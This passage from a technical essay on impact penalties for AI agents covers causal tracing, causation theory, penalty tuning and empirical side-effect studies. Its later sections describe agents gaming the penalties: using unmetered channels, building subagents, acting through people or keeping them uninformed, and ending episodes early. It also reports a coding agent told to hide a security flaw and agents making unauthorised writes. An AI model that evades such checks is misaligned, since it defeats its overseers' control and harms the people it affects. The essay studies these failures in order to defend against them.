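The poor results for attention weights fit a finding of *SPARTAN* (2024), which learns a graph of local influences between objects. Applying a threshold to ordinary attention was not enough to recover the right graph in complex environments. Training the model to use as few connections as possible worked better.

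Chuck and colleagues also join the interactions into chains. They build a graph with a node for each object at each time step and look for a path from the agent's action to a target object. This extends the one-step measure of causal action influence to effects that pass through other objects. They use the paths to choose training examples. An agent that misses its goal can still learn by treating wherever the object ended up as the goal, but it learns little this way if it never affected the object. Keeping only examples with a path from action to object made learning up to four times as efficient, and the interactions NCII identified worked about as well as the simulator's contact records.

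### Where the detectors go wrong

An impact penalty that relied on this detector could respond mostly to false alarms, because interactions are much rarer in ordinary use than in the balanced test sets. Chuck and colleagues report that interactions occur in 0.01% to 0.5% of cases in many of their environments. At 0.5%, 10,000 steps would contain 50 interactions. If the 5.1% error rate for block pushing applied equally to steps with and without an interaction, the detector would find about 47 of the 50 but also raise about 507 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its detections would be wrong.

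Errors also combine along a path. If the detector wrongly links a block the agent has moved to an obstacle, and the obstacle then hits the target, the graph shows a chain of effects that never happened. Chuck and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule in their environments with obstacles, requiring a direct interaction between the object the agent controls and the target. This rule is more stable, but it misses indirect effects, such as a vase falling over when a trolley hits a table.

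The type of network matters too. In the synthetic environment with six inputs, a Transformer version of NCII had an error rate of 41.3%, compared with 25.1% for the version in the table. Hiding an object from one attention layer doesn't stop information about it from spreading through later layers. Images are also harder than exact positions. In a simple Spriteworld scene, NCII had an error rate of 13.9% from images, even though the simulator had already separated the objects.

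A path of interactions is also a weaker requirement than a chain under Gallow's rules, because the contrasts along a path don't have to match. Suppose an arm scratches a table that has a vase on it. Without the arm, the table would have no scratch, so the arm interacts with the table. Without the table, the vase would fall, so the table interacts with the vase. The graph therefore has a path from the arm to the vase, although the scratch makes no difference to the vase. Under rule 0, the test would replace the scratched table with an unscratched one instead of removing it, and the trace would end at the table because the vase would be unaffected.

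*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a model that comes closer to this test. For each action a robot might take, the model generates a graph of which objects would affect which, and it predicts the results of all the actions under the same physical conditions. To compare two actions, it marks every object that is influenced under either one. Unmarked objects are certain to be the same in both predicted futures, so the number of marked objects is an upper limit on how many the choice of action affects. But the limit can be much too high, because if two balls collide on the far side of the room, the model marks both even though the robot did not cause the collision. The paper describes planned experiments but reports no results.

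### The remaining "what if" questions

Salmon wanted a theory of causation that did not rely on "what if" questions, but these methods still use them. Gallow's link test depends on what a variable's value would be if its parents were different, and NCII depends on what would happen if an object were missing. However, the methods don't require a long simulation of a world in which the agent did nothing. Each question concerns a single step, so errors in the model have less time to build up, and a backup that acts later can't hide the effect.

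Andreas and Günther (2022) try to avoid imagining the absence of the cause. They start with a model that contains the equations but no information about which events happen, then add the cause and check whether the effect follows from the equations. This method identifies each of two simultaneous causes separately, whereas Gallow's rules identify them only as a pair. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, they describe an earlier version of Gallow's theory as their strongest competitor. Their equations must still specify the results of combinations of events that may never have occurred, and a learned model has to get those results right.

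Observation alone can't always show what an action changed. Yang and colleagues prove that two models can predict the same results for every action and still differ on its effect in a particular case. Suppose a coin toss helps decide whether a vase falls. In one world, the vase falls on heads whether or not the robot acts. In another, it falls on heads if the robot does nothing and on tails if the robot acts. The vase falls half the time in both worlds, whether or not the robot acts, so we can't distinguish them from records of past falls. But for any given toss, the robot's action changes the outcome only in the second world. As with the exclusive-or, telling the worlds apart requires a simulator that can replay the same toss.

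Learned models can still estimate the outcome of an alternative action well when chance affects the actual and alternative outcomes in the same way. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) starts from the actual outcome and adds the difference the model predicts between the two actions' outcomes. If a ball rolled 12 cm and the model predicts 10 cm for the actual push and 4 cm for a gentler one, the estimate for the gentler push is 12 + 4 − 10 = 6 cm. In a simulated robot-hand task, the model explained 85.6% of the variation in the alternative outcomes with this correction and 38.1% without it. In the world where the robot's action reverses the coin's effect, the correction would shift the estimate in the wrong direction.

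Good predictions don't guarantee good answers to "what if" questions either. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes "counterfactual collapse", in which a model predicts plausible futures but fails to distinguish actions with different consequences. If a penalty were computed from such a model, the agent's actions would appear to change almost nothing. The paper proposes a measure of how well a model separates the results of different actions, which a designer could check before using the model to compute a penalty.

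### From a chain to a number

The simplest way to turn a trace into a penalty is to count the protected objects it reaches:

C = Σ wᵢxᵢ.

Here xᵢ is 1 if a trace from the agent's action reaches protected object i for the first time with a deviant step, and 0 otherwise. The object's weight is wᵢ. Suppose a robot pushes a trolley into a table, breaking a vase with a weight of 5 and a glass with a weight of 1. A cushion with a weight of 0 also falls off. C is 6, regardless of how hard the robot pushed.

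A penalty that counts only deviant steps depends on the direction of a change, whereas energy does not. When the robot lifts a vase off a conveyor belt, the vase ends up whole rather than broken. This is a default step, so it incurs no penalty. If the robot puts the vase back and it breaks, the step is deviant and the full penalty applies.

Chuck and colleagues count paths instead, and keep a training example only if it contains enough of them. The number of paths would be a poor measure of harm, because an arm, a trolley and a falling book could all carry the agent's influence to the same vase, making three paths but only one broken vase. Counting affected objects avoids this overcounting, although the total still depends on whether a folder of 10,000 files counts as one object or 10,000.

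The states also have to be coarse, or the penalty saturates. If the model records only whether a vase is whole or broken, a footstep scores zero, but so does a crack that doesn't break the vase. With coarse states and a correct model, the direct push, the trigger, the preempted backup and the removed safeguard all receive the vase's full weight. The rules link the removed safeguard to the breakage through a dependence process.

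In Gallow's examples, every equation is certain, but a designer could use probabilities for the remaining case, the manager who cancelled the contract. Suppose the manager has a 70% chance of cancelling after reading the agent's report and a 10% chance otherwise. The penalty for showing the report could then be the difference, 0.6, times the contract's weight. The designer would have to estimate both percentages from how managers have responded to similar reports, and an agent that found a more persuasive kind of report would get too small a penalty until someone updated the estimates.

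## Harms that no process connects to the agent

Energy meters and taint labels both fail to detect harm that results from removing a safeguard. Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse switches off the fire alarm, and a visitor later drops a lit cigarette. The alarm would have turned on the sprinklers, which would have put the fire out before it spread beyond one room. Instead, the warehouse burns down. All the heat comes from the cigarette and the goods on the shelves, and nothing travels from the agent to the flames.

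A pure production penalty charges the agent nothing for this fire, by the following argument:

1. An agent produces an effect only if a continuous process runs from the agent's action to the effect.
2. Switching off the alarm removed something that would have stopped the fire, and removing a preventer starts no process that reaches the building.
3. So the agent did not produce the destruction of the warehouse.
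4. A pure production penalty charges only for what the agent produces.
5. So the agent loses no reward for the fire.

The fourth step is true by definition. Philosophers disagree about the first three.

### Is switching off an alarm a cause?

Jonathan Schaffer denies that causes need a connecting process. *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow, 2023) describes his example of a gun in which a catch called the sear holds back a compressed spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, and the spring drives the striker into the cartridge. The trigger only removes what was holding the spring, so if causes had to be connected to their effects by a process, pulling a trigger would not cause a shot. Schaffer finds the same pattern in muscles, which contract when calcium disables a protein that prevents contraction. Even an ordinary push by a human hand therefore involves removing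 something that prevented the movement. The latch in the trigger test case works like the sear.

In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe accepts that such cases are everywhere but denies that they are causation. On his view, even holding someone's head under water does not strictly cause the death, because it works by keeping oxygen out. He calls the relation *quasi-causation*, and defines it by what a genuine causal process would have done if things had gone differently. Dowe concedes that people often can't tell the two apart, and that they play very similar roles in explaining events, in choosing means to an end, and arguably in assigning responsibility. He concludes that the distinction matters only in metaphysics. If so, a designer has no practical reason to exempt quasi-causation from a penalty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schaffer replied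 to Dowe that if quasi-causation plays the same role as causation, it has the better claim to be called causation.

On Hall's account, the burning depends on the agent's action but the agent didn't produce it, and both relations are real. He also shows why examining the chain of events more closely doesn't help. A second warehouse could have the same switch, cigarette and fire, but a sprinkler valve that rusted shut years ago. The agent does the same thing in both warehouses and the fire spreads in the same way, but in the second the alarm would have made no difference. (Hall's own example concerns an enemy pilot whose base either would or would not have ordered an attack.) To penalize the agent correctly for the fire, a measure has to account for what the valve, which stayed shut in both warehouses, would have done if the alarm had sounded.

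Skow argues that only some double prevention is causation. In *interrupting* double prevention, someone stops the preventer while it is already holding something back. The sear was holding back the spring while the gun was cocked, so pulling the trigger causes the shot. In *blocking* double prevention, someone stops the preventer before it has begun. The agent switched off the alarm at ten o'clock, when there was no fire to hold back, so this was blocking, and on Skow's view the agent didn't cause the warehouse to burn. If the agent had instead shut off the sprinklers at five past midnight, while they were confining the fire to one room, it would have been a cause.

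An agent can interrupt something and still be blocking. In a real case that Skow cites, a judge sent a telegram telling an operator not to deliver a warning to a man whose killers were on their way. This was also blocking, because the warning had already been sent but wasn't yet holding the killers back.

Skow's distinction helps show which cases a tracer of local effects can reach. A preventer that is holding something back is normally next to it, so neighbouring steps lead from the trigger to the sear to the spring. Nothing similar links the alarm switch to a fire that hasn't started. But the distinction would make a poor rule for a penalty. An agent would be penalized for the whole warehouse if it shut off the sprinklers at 12:05 but not at all if it did so at 11:55, so it would learn to disable safeguards early.

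### Dowe's clauses, applied to the alarm

Dowe's definition of prevention says that A prevented B if A occurred, B did not, and something else, x, occurred such that:

- **P1:** A interacted with the process due to x.
- **P2:** If A had not occurred, x would have caused B.

Let A be the agent switching off the alarm, B the sprinklers opening, and x the caretaker arming the alarm that morning. The agent cut the electric current that kept the alarm running, so P1 holds. Without the agent's action, the armed alarm would have detected the smoke and opened the sprinklers, so P2 also holds. The agent therefore prevented the sprinklers from opening.

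The step from dry sprinklers to a ruined warehouse needs Dowe's definition of omission. The absence of A quasi-caused B if B occurred, A did not, and there was an x such that:

- **O1:** x caused B.
- **O2:** If A had occurred, it would have prevented B by interacting with x.

Now A is the opening of the sprinklers, B is the burning of the warehouse, and x is the dropped cigarette. The cigarette caused the burning, and water would have prevented it by taking heat from the fire. Together, the two results imply that the agent quasi-caused the destruction of the warehouse.

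P1 and O1 concern what actually happened, so a meter can check them. P2 and O2 are counterfactuals, and answering them requires a model.

### What each proxy reads

Suppose the switch takes a push of 5 newtons over one centimetre. On one night in 100, a fire starts that destroys the warehouse unless the sprinklers open. For the information measures, suppose the agent chooses at random whether to switch off the alarm.

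| Measure | Reading for the switch | Reading for the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Energy passed on by the agent | 0.05 J | 0 |
| Information, one short step at a time | 1 bit | 0 |
| Information, from the switch to the next morning | 1 bit | 0.005 bits |
| Taint labels | 1 labelled setting | 0 |
| Gallow's rules, productive processes only | The alarm's weight | 0 |
| Gallow's rules, all processes | The alarm's weight | The warehouse's weight |

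The energy meter registers the switch, but the resulting penalty does not account for the fire. The reading is the same 0.05 J on the 99 nights without a fire, and the same for a light switch. Raising λ until 0.05 J deterred the agent would also stop it from opening doors.

Penalizing the agent for released energy, which helps with triggers, doesn't help here because the cigarette released the energy, not the switch. A designer could extend the penalty to energy released by everything in contact with the switch. That would include the wall behind it and therefore the whole warehouse, but it would also include the whole warehouse when the agent flipped a light switch.

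The 0.005 bits is an average over all nights. For a night when the warehouse burns, the local value is log₂(0.01 / 0.005) = 1 bit, because switching off the alarm makes a ruined warehouse twice as likely as a random choice does. The score would be the same for a garden shed, since it depends on probabilities and not on how much is lost. Labels do no better, because a checker that follows implicit flows could carry the agent's label as far as the valve that stayed shut, but not to the fire.

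The full version of the tracing rules handles the case best. Gallow applies them to a very similar one, in which James steals some jewels after Dalton has disabled the museum's alarm. For the warehouse, let D be 1 if the agent disables the alarm, F if a fire starts, R if the alarm rings and opens the sprinklers, and B if the warehouse burns down:

R := F ∧ ¬D, B := F ∧ ¬R, with D = F = 1.

The symbol ∧ means "and". Changing D to 0 makes the alarm ring, and changing R to 1 saves the warehouse, so the trace runs from D to R to B. As with the foam mat, this is a dependence process, so a designer who keeps only productive processes excludes the chain. As with the deleted file, Dalton still counts as a cause of the theft even if someone else would otherwise have cut the museum's power. But the rules work only if someone has already written an equation in which the alarm stops fires.

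### Charging for changes to listed safeguards

The simplest fix is to list the safeguards and penalise the agent for disabling them. Suppose the warehouse is worth 10,000 points and there is a fire on 1% of nights. Leaving the alarm off overnight then raises expected damage by 100 points. Over a ten-hour night, that justifies a penalty of 10 points an hour, or 5 points for turning the alarm off during half an hour of maintenance.

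Penalizing the agent for each hour the alarm is off works better than penalizing it for each change. A penalty for each change would also apply to switching the alarm back on, so the agent would do best to leave it off after the maintenance.

This repair keeps almost all of the promised freedom from counterfactuals. The designer considers them once, when choosing the weights, and during training the software only checks whether the agent has disabled something on the list. That check doesn't depend on whether a caretaker would have switched off the alarm an hour later.

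The drawback is that the penalty ignores circumstances. It is the same even if the warehouse is empty or the sprinkler valve rusted shut years ago. The list will also have gaps. An agent that tapes a bag over the smoke detector leaves the alarm switched on, and one that wedges open a fire door may not touch anything on the list. Inspecting objects one at a time won't reveal every safeguard, because an object's surroundings determine whether it is one. A foam mat protects a vase only if something might knock the vase over. Training will tend to push the agent toward the gaps, since disabling an unlisted safeguard carries no penalty.

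### Adding Dowe's clause

A designer could instead build Dowe's clauses into the penalty. The meter would find the processes the agent interacted with (P1), and a model would predict what those processes would have done otherwise. This is narrower than an inaction baseline because it covers only those processes. If the arm smashes a vase directly, the penalty needs no counterfactual.

For the alarm, however, applying P2 and O2 takes a long simulation. The model has to simulate the night from ten o'clock onward and predict the smoke, the alarm, the valve and the water. If it wrongly predicts that the valve would have stuck, the penalty for the fire is zero. For harms like this one, the method therefore loses most of its promised freedom from such predictions.

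The designer also needs a rule for how to imagine the alternative. In *Would-Cause Semantics*, Dowe (2009) calls it a mistake to have said that his account would work with any theory of counterfactuals. In David Lewis's influential theory, one considers the possible world most like ours in which the imagined event happens, preferably through one small breach of the laws of nature. This works fairly well for removing an event but can fail for adding one.

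In Dowe's example, Billy shoots down an enemy plane, and the wreck sets fire to some grass. The closest world in which the enemy attacks Billy's ally Suzy is one where Billy's gun jammed, because reassembling the scattered plane would take many breaches of natural law. That world has no wreck and no grass fire, so the enemy's failure to attack Suzy counts as a quasi-cause of the fire.

A poorly designed simulator could produce the same error in the warehouse. Suppose the agent scratched the floor on its way to the switch. If the simulator makes the sprinklers open by cancelling the agent's whole visit, the scratch disappears too, and the dry sprinklers seem to have caused it. Dowe shows that causal models avoid the problem by setting the relevant variable directly and leaving earlier events unchanged. A simulator can do this by opening the valve at midnight.

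O2 is also difficult because it contains a counterfactual within a counterfactual. To say that the sprinklers *would have prevented* the burning, one imagines that they opened, and then asks what would have happened in that imagined world if they had not. On Lewis's theory, the small breach of law that opened the sprinklers may change the imagined world's laws and therefore the answer. This problem is less serious in a simulator, where the rules stay the same when someone edits the state.

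Backups are a problem for this repair too. If the caretaker would have switched off the alarm at eleven, P2 fails, because the sprinklers would have stayed shut without the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds an alternative clause for this case, which is met if a backup would have occurred and prevented the same thing. Dowe has another for cases where two preventers both act, which depends on what would have happened if neither had.

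Koons, in *Review of Physical Causation by Phil Dowe*, objects that the clause for two preventers makes almost any event a preventer. If neither the agent's action nor a sneeze in the next street had occurred, the sprinklers would have opened, so the sneeze seems to have helped keep them shut. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that irrelevant events fail P1, which seems right because the sneeze never interacted with the alarm. But Koons also points out that Dowe's account of prevention has the same problem with backups that Dowe finds in counterfactual theories of causation. A designer who adopts the clauses will have that problem too, and will need to query the model an extra time whenever a backup might exist.

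### Running a dependence measure alongside

The remaining repair keeps the production measure and adds a conventional comparison with inaction. For each protected object, the agent pays for whichever reading is larger:

C = Σ wᵢ max(pᵢ, dᵢ).

Here pᵢ is 1 if a process from the agent damaged object i, and dᵢ is 1 if the object would have been undamaged if the agent had done nothing. Adding pᵢ and dᵢ instead would penalize ordinary damage twice.

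| What the agent does | p | d | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets fire to the warehouse | 1 | 1 | Full |
| Sets fire to it an hour before an arsonist would have | 1 | 0 | Full |
| Switches off the alarm | 0 | 1 | Full |
| Switches off the alarm an hour before the caretaker would have | 0 | 0 | None |

The combined measures still miss the case in the last row, because no process from the agent reaches the warehouse and the warehouse would have burned anyway. Gallow's full rules would penalize this case, and so would a list of safeguards.

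As the tornado case showed, the designer has to measure how the final outcome depends on the agent's action, rather than measure dependence link by link. Otherwise the designer would penalize a robot that rushed towards a fire with an extinguisher and got stuck in a doorway, even though the fire would have spread just the same if the robot had never set out.

This repair gives up the most, because it brings back the full simulation of a world in which the agent did nothing, along with the unclear meaning of "nothing" and the model's errors. It keeps a minimum penalty that the model can't reduce. A wrong prediction can hide the agent's part in a fire that someone else started, but not a fire that the agent started, so the combination is better than a dependence measure alone. Where a building has a few well-known safeguards, listing them as well takes little work and covers the case in the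 last row.

### When the agent does nothing

Suppose the agent leaves the alarm alone, but sees smoke on a camera and calls nobody. It has transferred and disabled nothing, and a penalty based on comparison with inaction is zero by construction. Dowe's omission clauses cover this case, but also far too many others. By the same clauses, Dowe's failure to fly to the Antarctic and intervene in a shark attack quasi-caused the deaths of some penguins. He suggests that people tell such cases apart partly by what someone knew or intended, and by whether they had a duty of care. An impact penalty measures none of these. A designer who wants the agent to report smoke can make reporting part of the task and take away reward when the agent fails to do it.

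## Putting the measurement into training and testing the result

A designer can use a measure C in three ways. Training can subtract λC from the reward, as in the examples so far, or cap the total C of an episode. Alternatively, separate software can block high-impact actions while the agent runs. These methods can produce different behaviour even with the same measure.

### Two routes for one box

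Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 0.5 points for each step. On the direct route, it takes five steps and transfers 20 J to the box and 6 J to chairs and vases. On a detour, it takes nine steps and transfers 20 J to the box and nothing to other objects. Every weight is 1, and there is no discounting.

| Plan | Return without a penalty | C | Return with a penalty |
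|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 7.5 | 26 | 7.5 − 26λ |
| Detour | 5.5 | 20 | 5.5 − 20λ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No value of λ makes the robot take the detour the designer wants. The detour beats the direct route only if λ is above one third, and it beats doing nothing only if λ is below 0.275. As λ rises, the robot takes the direct route until about 0.29 and then does nothing.

No λ selects the detour unless it earns more points per joule than the direct route. Here the detour earns 0.275 and the direct route earns 0.288, so none does. If the task were worth 12 points instead of 10, the detour would earn slightly more per joule, and any λ between 0.333 and 0.375 would select it. But a designer could easily miss that range. Someone who starts at 0.5 and lowers λ by 0.1 at a time will find that the robot does nothing at 0.4 and takes the direct route at 0.3. *Challenges for Using Impact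 Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) warns that tuning with a fixed step size may always jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

Tuning λ also can't correct a penalty that measures the wrong thing. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI system runs a chemical plant and loses reward for each kilogram of waste. The reaction that produces the least waste may produce mostly toxic waste, while another produces a larger amount of harmless waste. With a high λ the system shuts the plant down, and with a lower one it can still use the toxic reaction. Fixing this requires giving the two kinds of waste different weights.

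### Penalty, cap and limiter

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract λC from the reward | No limit on C, but each unit of impact must earn at least λ points | A log of what happened |
| Cap C during training | C stays under the cap if training succeeds and new situations resemble the training ones | A log, and a cap that the task can meet |
| Block actions at run time | C stays under the limit if the predictions are right | A prediction of what each action will transfer |

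A cap on impact can make the robot take the detour even when no value of λ does. If the robot may transfer at most 20 J per episode, the direct route is ruled out, and the detour earns 5.5 points while doing nothing earns 0. But many standard methods for constrained learning cap the *average* over episodes. The robot can then take the direct route and hit the furniture in 77% of episodes, and do nothing in the rest. This satisfies the cap, with an average impact of 20 J, and earns an average of 5.8 points, more than always taking the detour. The designer therefore needs a cap that applies to each episode separately.

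The designer also has to know where to set the cap. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rejected a cap on total force because setting one requires knowing in advance the least force the task needs. In the box example, a cap of 15 J makes the task impossible, and a cap of 30 J allows the direct route.

Combining a cap with a penalty can weaken both. Some training methods enforce a cap by ending the episode with a probability δ that rises with the violation, and they multiply the reward by 1 − δ. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this also shrinks the penalty. If a step earns 2 points and its penalty is 6, the agent receives −4 points. If the same step also breaks the cap badly enough to make δ 0.9, the agent receives only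 −0.4. The paper solves this by making every reward non-negative and replacing the penalty with a bounded bonus for good behaviour. For an impact measure, the bonus could shrink as C grows, although a bonus at every step may give the agent a reason to take longer.

Only a run-time limiter can protect the surroundings before the agent has learned anything, and it is still needed afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found that energy limits during training didn't guarantee that a policy would respect them later, whereas filtering its commands did. But a limiter doesn't teach the robot a better plan. If the limiter stops the robot at the first chair and the robot knows only the direct route, it leaves the box halfway across the room. It is probably best to use a penalty or a cap in training and keep the limiter for deployment.

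### Adjusting λ while the agent works

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid choosing λ in advance. After each decision, their system receives a report of the loss ℓ, which is 0 if no harm occurred and at most 1. It then updates λ:

λ_new = λ_old + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a decision with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and each harmless decision lowers it by 0.015. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually settles at or below α, whatever situations the agent meets.

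The test used 300 real software issues. For each issue, a coding agent wrote three patches, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten calls to a weaker model scored each patch. The penalty was the total difference between these scores and the scores for a minimal patch, which was always safe. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a flawed patch 5.0% of the time, but it solved only 14.3% of the issues, compared with 12.0% when it always chose the minimal patch and 29.0% when it always chose the most thorough one.

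With the box, this method would meet its target without the robot finding the detour. Each direct trip counts as a loss of 1. After one direct trip, λ rises well above the point where the robot stops working. The robot does nothing for 19 rounds while λ falls, and then makes another direct trip. The average loss is exactly 5%, but the robot moves the box only once in 20 rounds.

The method also needs reports of actual harm from a source other than the meter. Overman and Bayati add that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average.

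### Exempting what the task requires

Exempting the 20 J that the task itself requires solves the problem in the box example. The direct route then returns 7.5 − 6λ and the detour returns 5.5, so the detour is better for any λ above one third. The detour no longer incurs a penalty, so no λ is too high, and the designer can choose a large value instead of searching for a narrow range.

The exemption also removes a safeguard. Overman and Bayati's proof requires a penalty above zero for every action except the fallback, so that a high enough λ always makes the agent choose the fallback. If an exempt action turns out to be harmful, λ can rise indefinitely without stopping the agent from taking it.

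Somebody also has to decide what the task requires. In software, they can do this by listing the permitted changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests language-model agents this way on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task comes with a set of authorised writes, meaning changes to stored data or messages sent. A program counts any write outside this set as collateral damage, apart from a few bookkeeping changes. For example, a request to reply to a customer's email about an outage doesn't authorise a comment on the linked internal ticket. If a request could refer to either of two emails, the authorised set is empty, because the agent should ask first.

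Across 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised write. The share was 38.8% for ambiguous requests and 8.4% for the rest, although the instructions told the models to ask when a request was ambiguous. These results are a strong argument against letting an agent define its own exemption. An agent that writes to the wrong record because it misread the request would probably also classify that write as part of the task.

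An optimising agent can exploit even a carefully written exemption. Suppose the meter ignores all energy that passes from the robot to the box. The robot can then take the direct route and push the chairs aside with the box. All 26 J leave the robot through an exempt contact, so C is zero. To prevent this, the meter has to follow the contacts beyond the box and count the energy the box passes to the chairs.

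A fixed allowance creates a different loophole. If the first 20 J are exempt from the penalty whichever object receives them, a robot that learns to slide the box with 14 J can transfer another 6 J to the furniture without penalty. The allowance should therefore apply only to the box.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to identify the consequences of completing a task, so that the agent may reverse its other changes but not those consequences. The same graph could help define an exemption from the penalty, but it wouldn't separate wanted consequences from unwanted ones. Toxic waste is as much a consequence of running the chemical plant as the product is, so a person would still have to specify that only the product is exempt.

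### What earlier penalties led agents to do

Most earlier impact penalties compare the outcome with a baseline, and several made agents behave worse than they did without a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues measured this with a performance score that the agent never sees, an idea from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. On their scale, 1 means the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 means the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

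In the sushi restaurant, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8. An agent penalized for lost reachability compared with the starting state took the dish and scored 0, a failure called interference. With the vase on the conveyor belt, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98. Some penalties with an inaction baseline reduced this to 0 because the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt, a failure called offsetting.

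A third failure was saturation. One measure penalised the agent according to how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. In the sushi restaurant, the starting state soon became unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on behaviour. In another environment, the agent had to push a box out of its way. The measure gave the maximum penalty for pushing the box to the side, where it could be moved back, as well as for pushing it into a corner, where it was stuck. The agent took the shorter path, which pushed the box into the corner, and scored 0. With relative reachability, which counts how many states become harder to reach, the agent scored close to 1.

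Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each environment, and kept the one with the best hidden score. This compares the penalties fairly at their best, but it overstates how well they would work in practice, because a designer who needs a penalty can't use the hidden score to choose λ. If they could calculate that score for a real task, they could train the agent on it directly.

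Penalties did less well in larger environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes grid worlds with patterns that can grow and change on their own. A penalty for deviating from the starting state produced large negative rewards soon after an episode began, which seemed so random that they obscured the task reward. It also encouraged agents to undo the environment's natural changes. In other tasks, safety remained "quite poor" even at the best λ.

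Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot to carry an object across a room without moving anything else. They exempted the object that the robot had to carry. At each step, the reward changed by

λ(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ),

where dₜ is the total distance of all the other objects from their starting positions. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot succeeded, and in which it succeeded without leaving anything else out of place.

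| Training | Success | Success without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.7 | 35.5 |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0 | 10.5 |
| λ adjusted automatically to meet a constraint | 30.8 | 15.2 |
| No penalty at first, penalty later | 80.1 | 46.5 |

Of the 20 training runs with a penalty from the start, including versions with extra prediction tasks, 16 ended with a success rate below 10%. In the failed runs, the robots usually picked up the object, which earned a bonus, and ended the episode a few steps later to avoid any penalty. Training the robots on the task before adding the penalty solved this problem. The automatic method was sensitive to its initial λ. The figures in the table are for an initial value of 1, but the robot never succeeded with an initial value of 15.

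This is the clearest evidence that a penalty with a task exemption can reduce side effects in a fairly complex environment. But more than half of the episodes still ended in failure or with something out of place. The method also requires the robot to cause damage freely during the first stage, so that stage should be run in a simulator.

Without discounting, Ni and colleagues' changes in reward add up to −λ times the final distance. Naiff and Goel describe another stepwise measure that ends up depending only on the final state. Such a penalty lets the robot move a chair and put it back without penalty, and Ni and colleagues' robots learned to do this in about 5% of episodes. A penalty on transfers would count both movements, so it would also discourage some useful tidying. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent going out shopping should close the door behind it because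 wind could otherwise knock over a vase, but closing the door would count as an extra transfer.

### The nearest thing to a production penalty

A few searches turned up no agent trained with a penalty on transfers traced from the agent to bystanding objects, though several agents come close. This is weak evidence that no such agent exists, since a study of one might use other terms.

The penalty for Ni and colleagues' robot counts only objects outside the task, but it compares their positions with the starting state, so the robot would lose reward if a person moved a chair. The energy-tank systems measure energy transfers, but they limit the robot's total energy and don't track which objects receive it. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) trains agents with a penalty measured in bits, but the penalty covers what the agents' actions reveal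 about hidden information, not what those actions change.

The closest is probably the robot hand that Huang, Zambelli and colleagues trained to be gentle. Their penalty starts from the increase in force that each touch sensor measures during a step:

m = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ).

Each sensor adds a penalty of m(1 − a), where a is the acceptability of the increase, which falls from nearly 1 for small increases to nearly 0 for large ones. With the paper's settings, an increase of 1 adds 0.12 points to the penalty and an increase of 4 adds 3.93. The penalty measures what the hand does through physical contact and uses no baseline, so a loose shelf overhead wouldn't change it. But it applies to the target object as much as to anything else, and it doesn't follow effects beyond the first contact.

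With this penalty alone, the hand learned to avoid all contact, because it was penalized before it ever earned the task reward. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues solved this by adding a reward for curiosity about the penalty. The agent earned extra reward when the penalty for a light contact was higher or lower than it had predicted, which encouraged gentle contact.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have so far mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them, not when training them. The paper trains agents on negative examples, but none of its agents learned to ask for clarification when a request named an ambiguous contact.

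### Lowering the reading without lowering the harm

Training rewards any behaviour that lowers C, even if it leaves the damage unchanged. Each way of lowering C without changing the damage produces signs that a designer can look for.

**Unmetered channels.** A robot whose meter gives air a weight of zero can blow a vase over with a fan. In software, meters often count only writes, as the one in *Task Success Is Not Enough* does. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies cases in which reading something does damage that can't be undone within the episode. An everyday example is a single-use link, which stops working once opened. The main sign of an unmetered channel is that C falls during training while an independent count of the damage doesn't. With an energy meter, another sign is an object that gains energy when the log shows no contact.

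**Work handed to other agents.** Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how an agent can avoid an impact penalty by building another agent. In his grid world, an agent loses reward if its latest action changes its ability to reach a red button, compared with skipping that action. It builds a second agent programmed to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. The first agent incurs no penalty for this, because it could still reach the button just as quickly. It then stands still, which guarantees a penalty of zero whatever the second agent does.

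Armstrong's general explanation is that these penalties depend on what the agent *could* do, so the agent can avoid them by restricting itself. A production measure counts what the agent does, so the agent can't avoid it that way, but it can by building a helper that falls outside the agent boundary. Armstrong also shows that a helper is hard to define. In one version, the "helper" is a rolling boulder, which has no choices to restrict. Task reward that keeps arriving while the agent's own transfers have almost stopped suggests that the agent is using a helper.

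The robot could ask a person to carry the box along the direct route. If the penalty leaves out what people do in response to the agent, the agent can avoid it by acting through them. But if the penalty includes everything people do afterwards, the agent can lower it by keeping them uninformed or inactive. A designer can compare the damage people cause after messages from the agent with the damage they cause otherwise, and check whether the difference grows during training.

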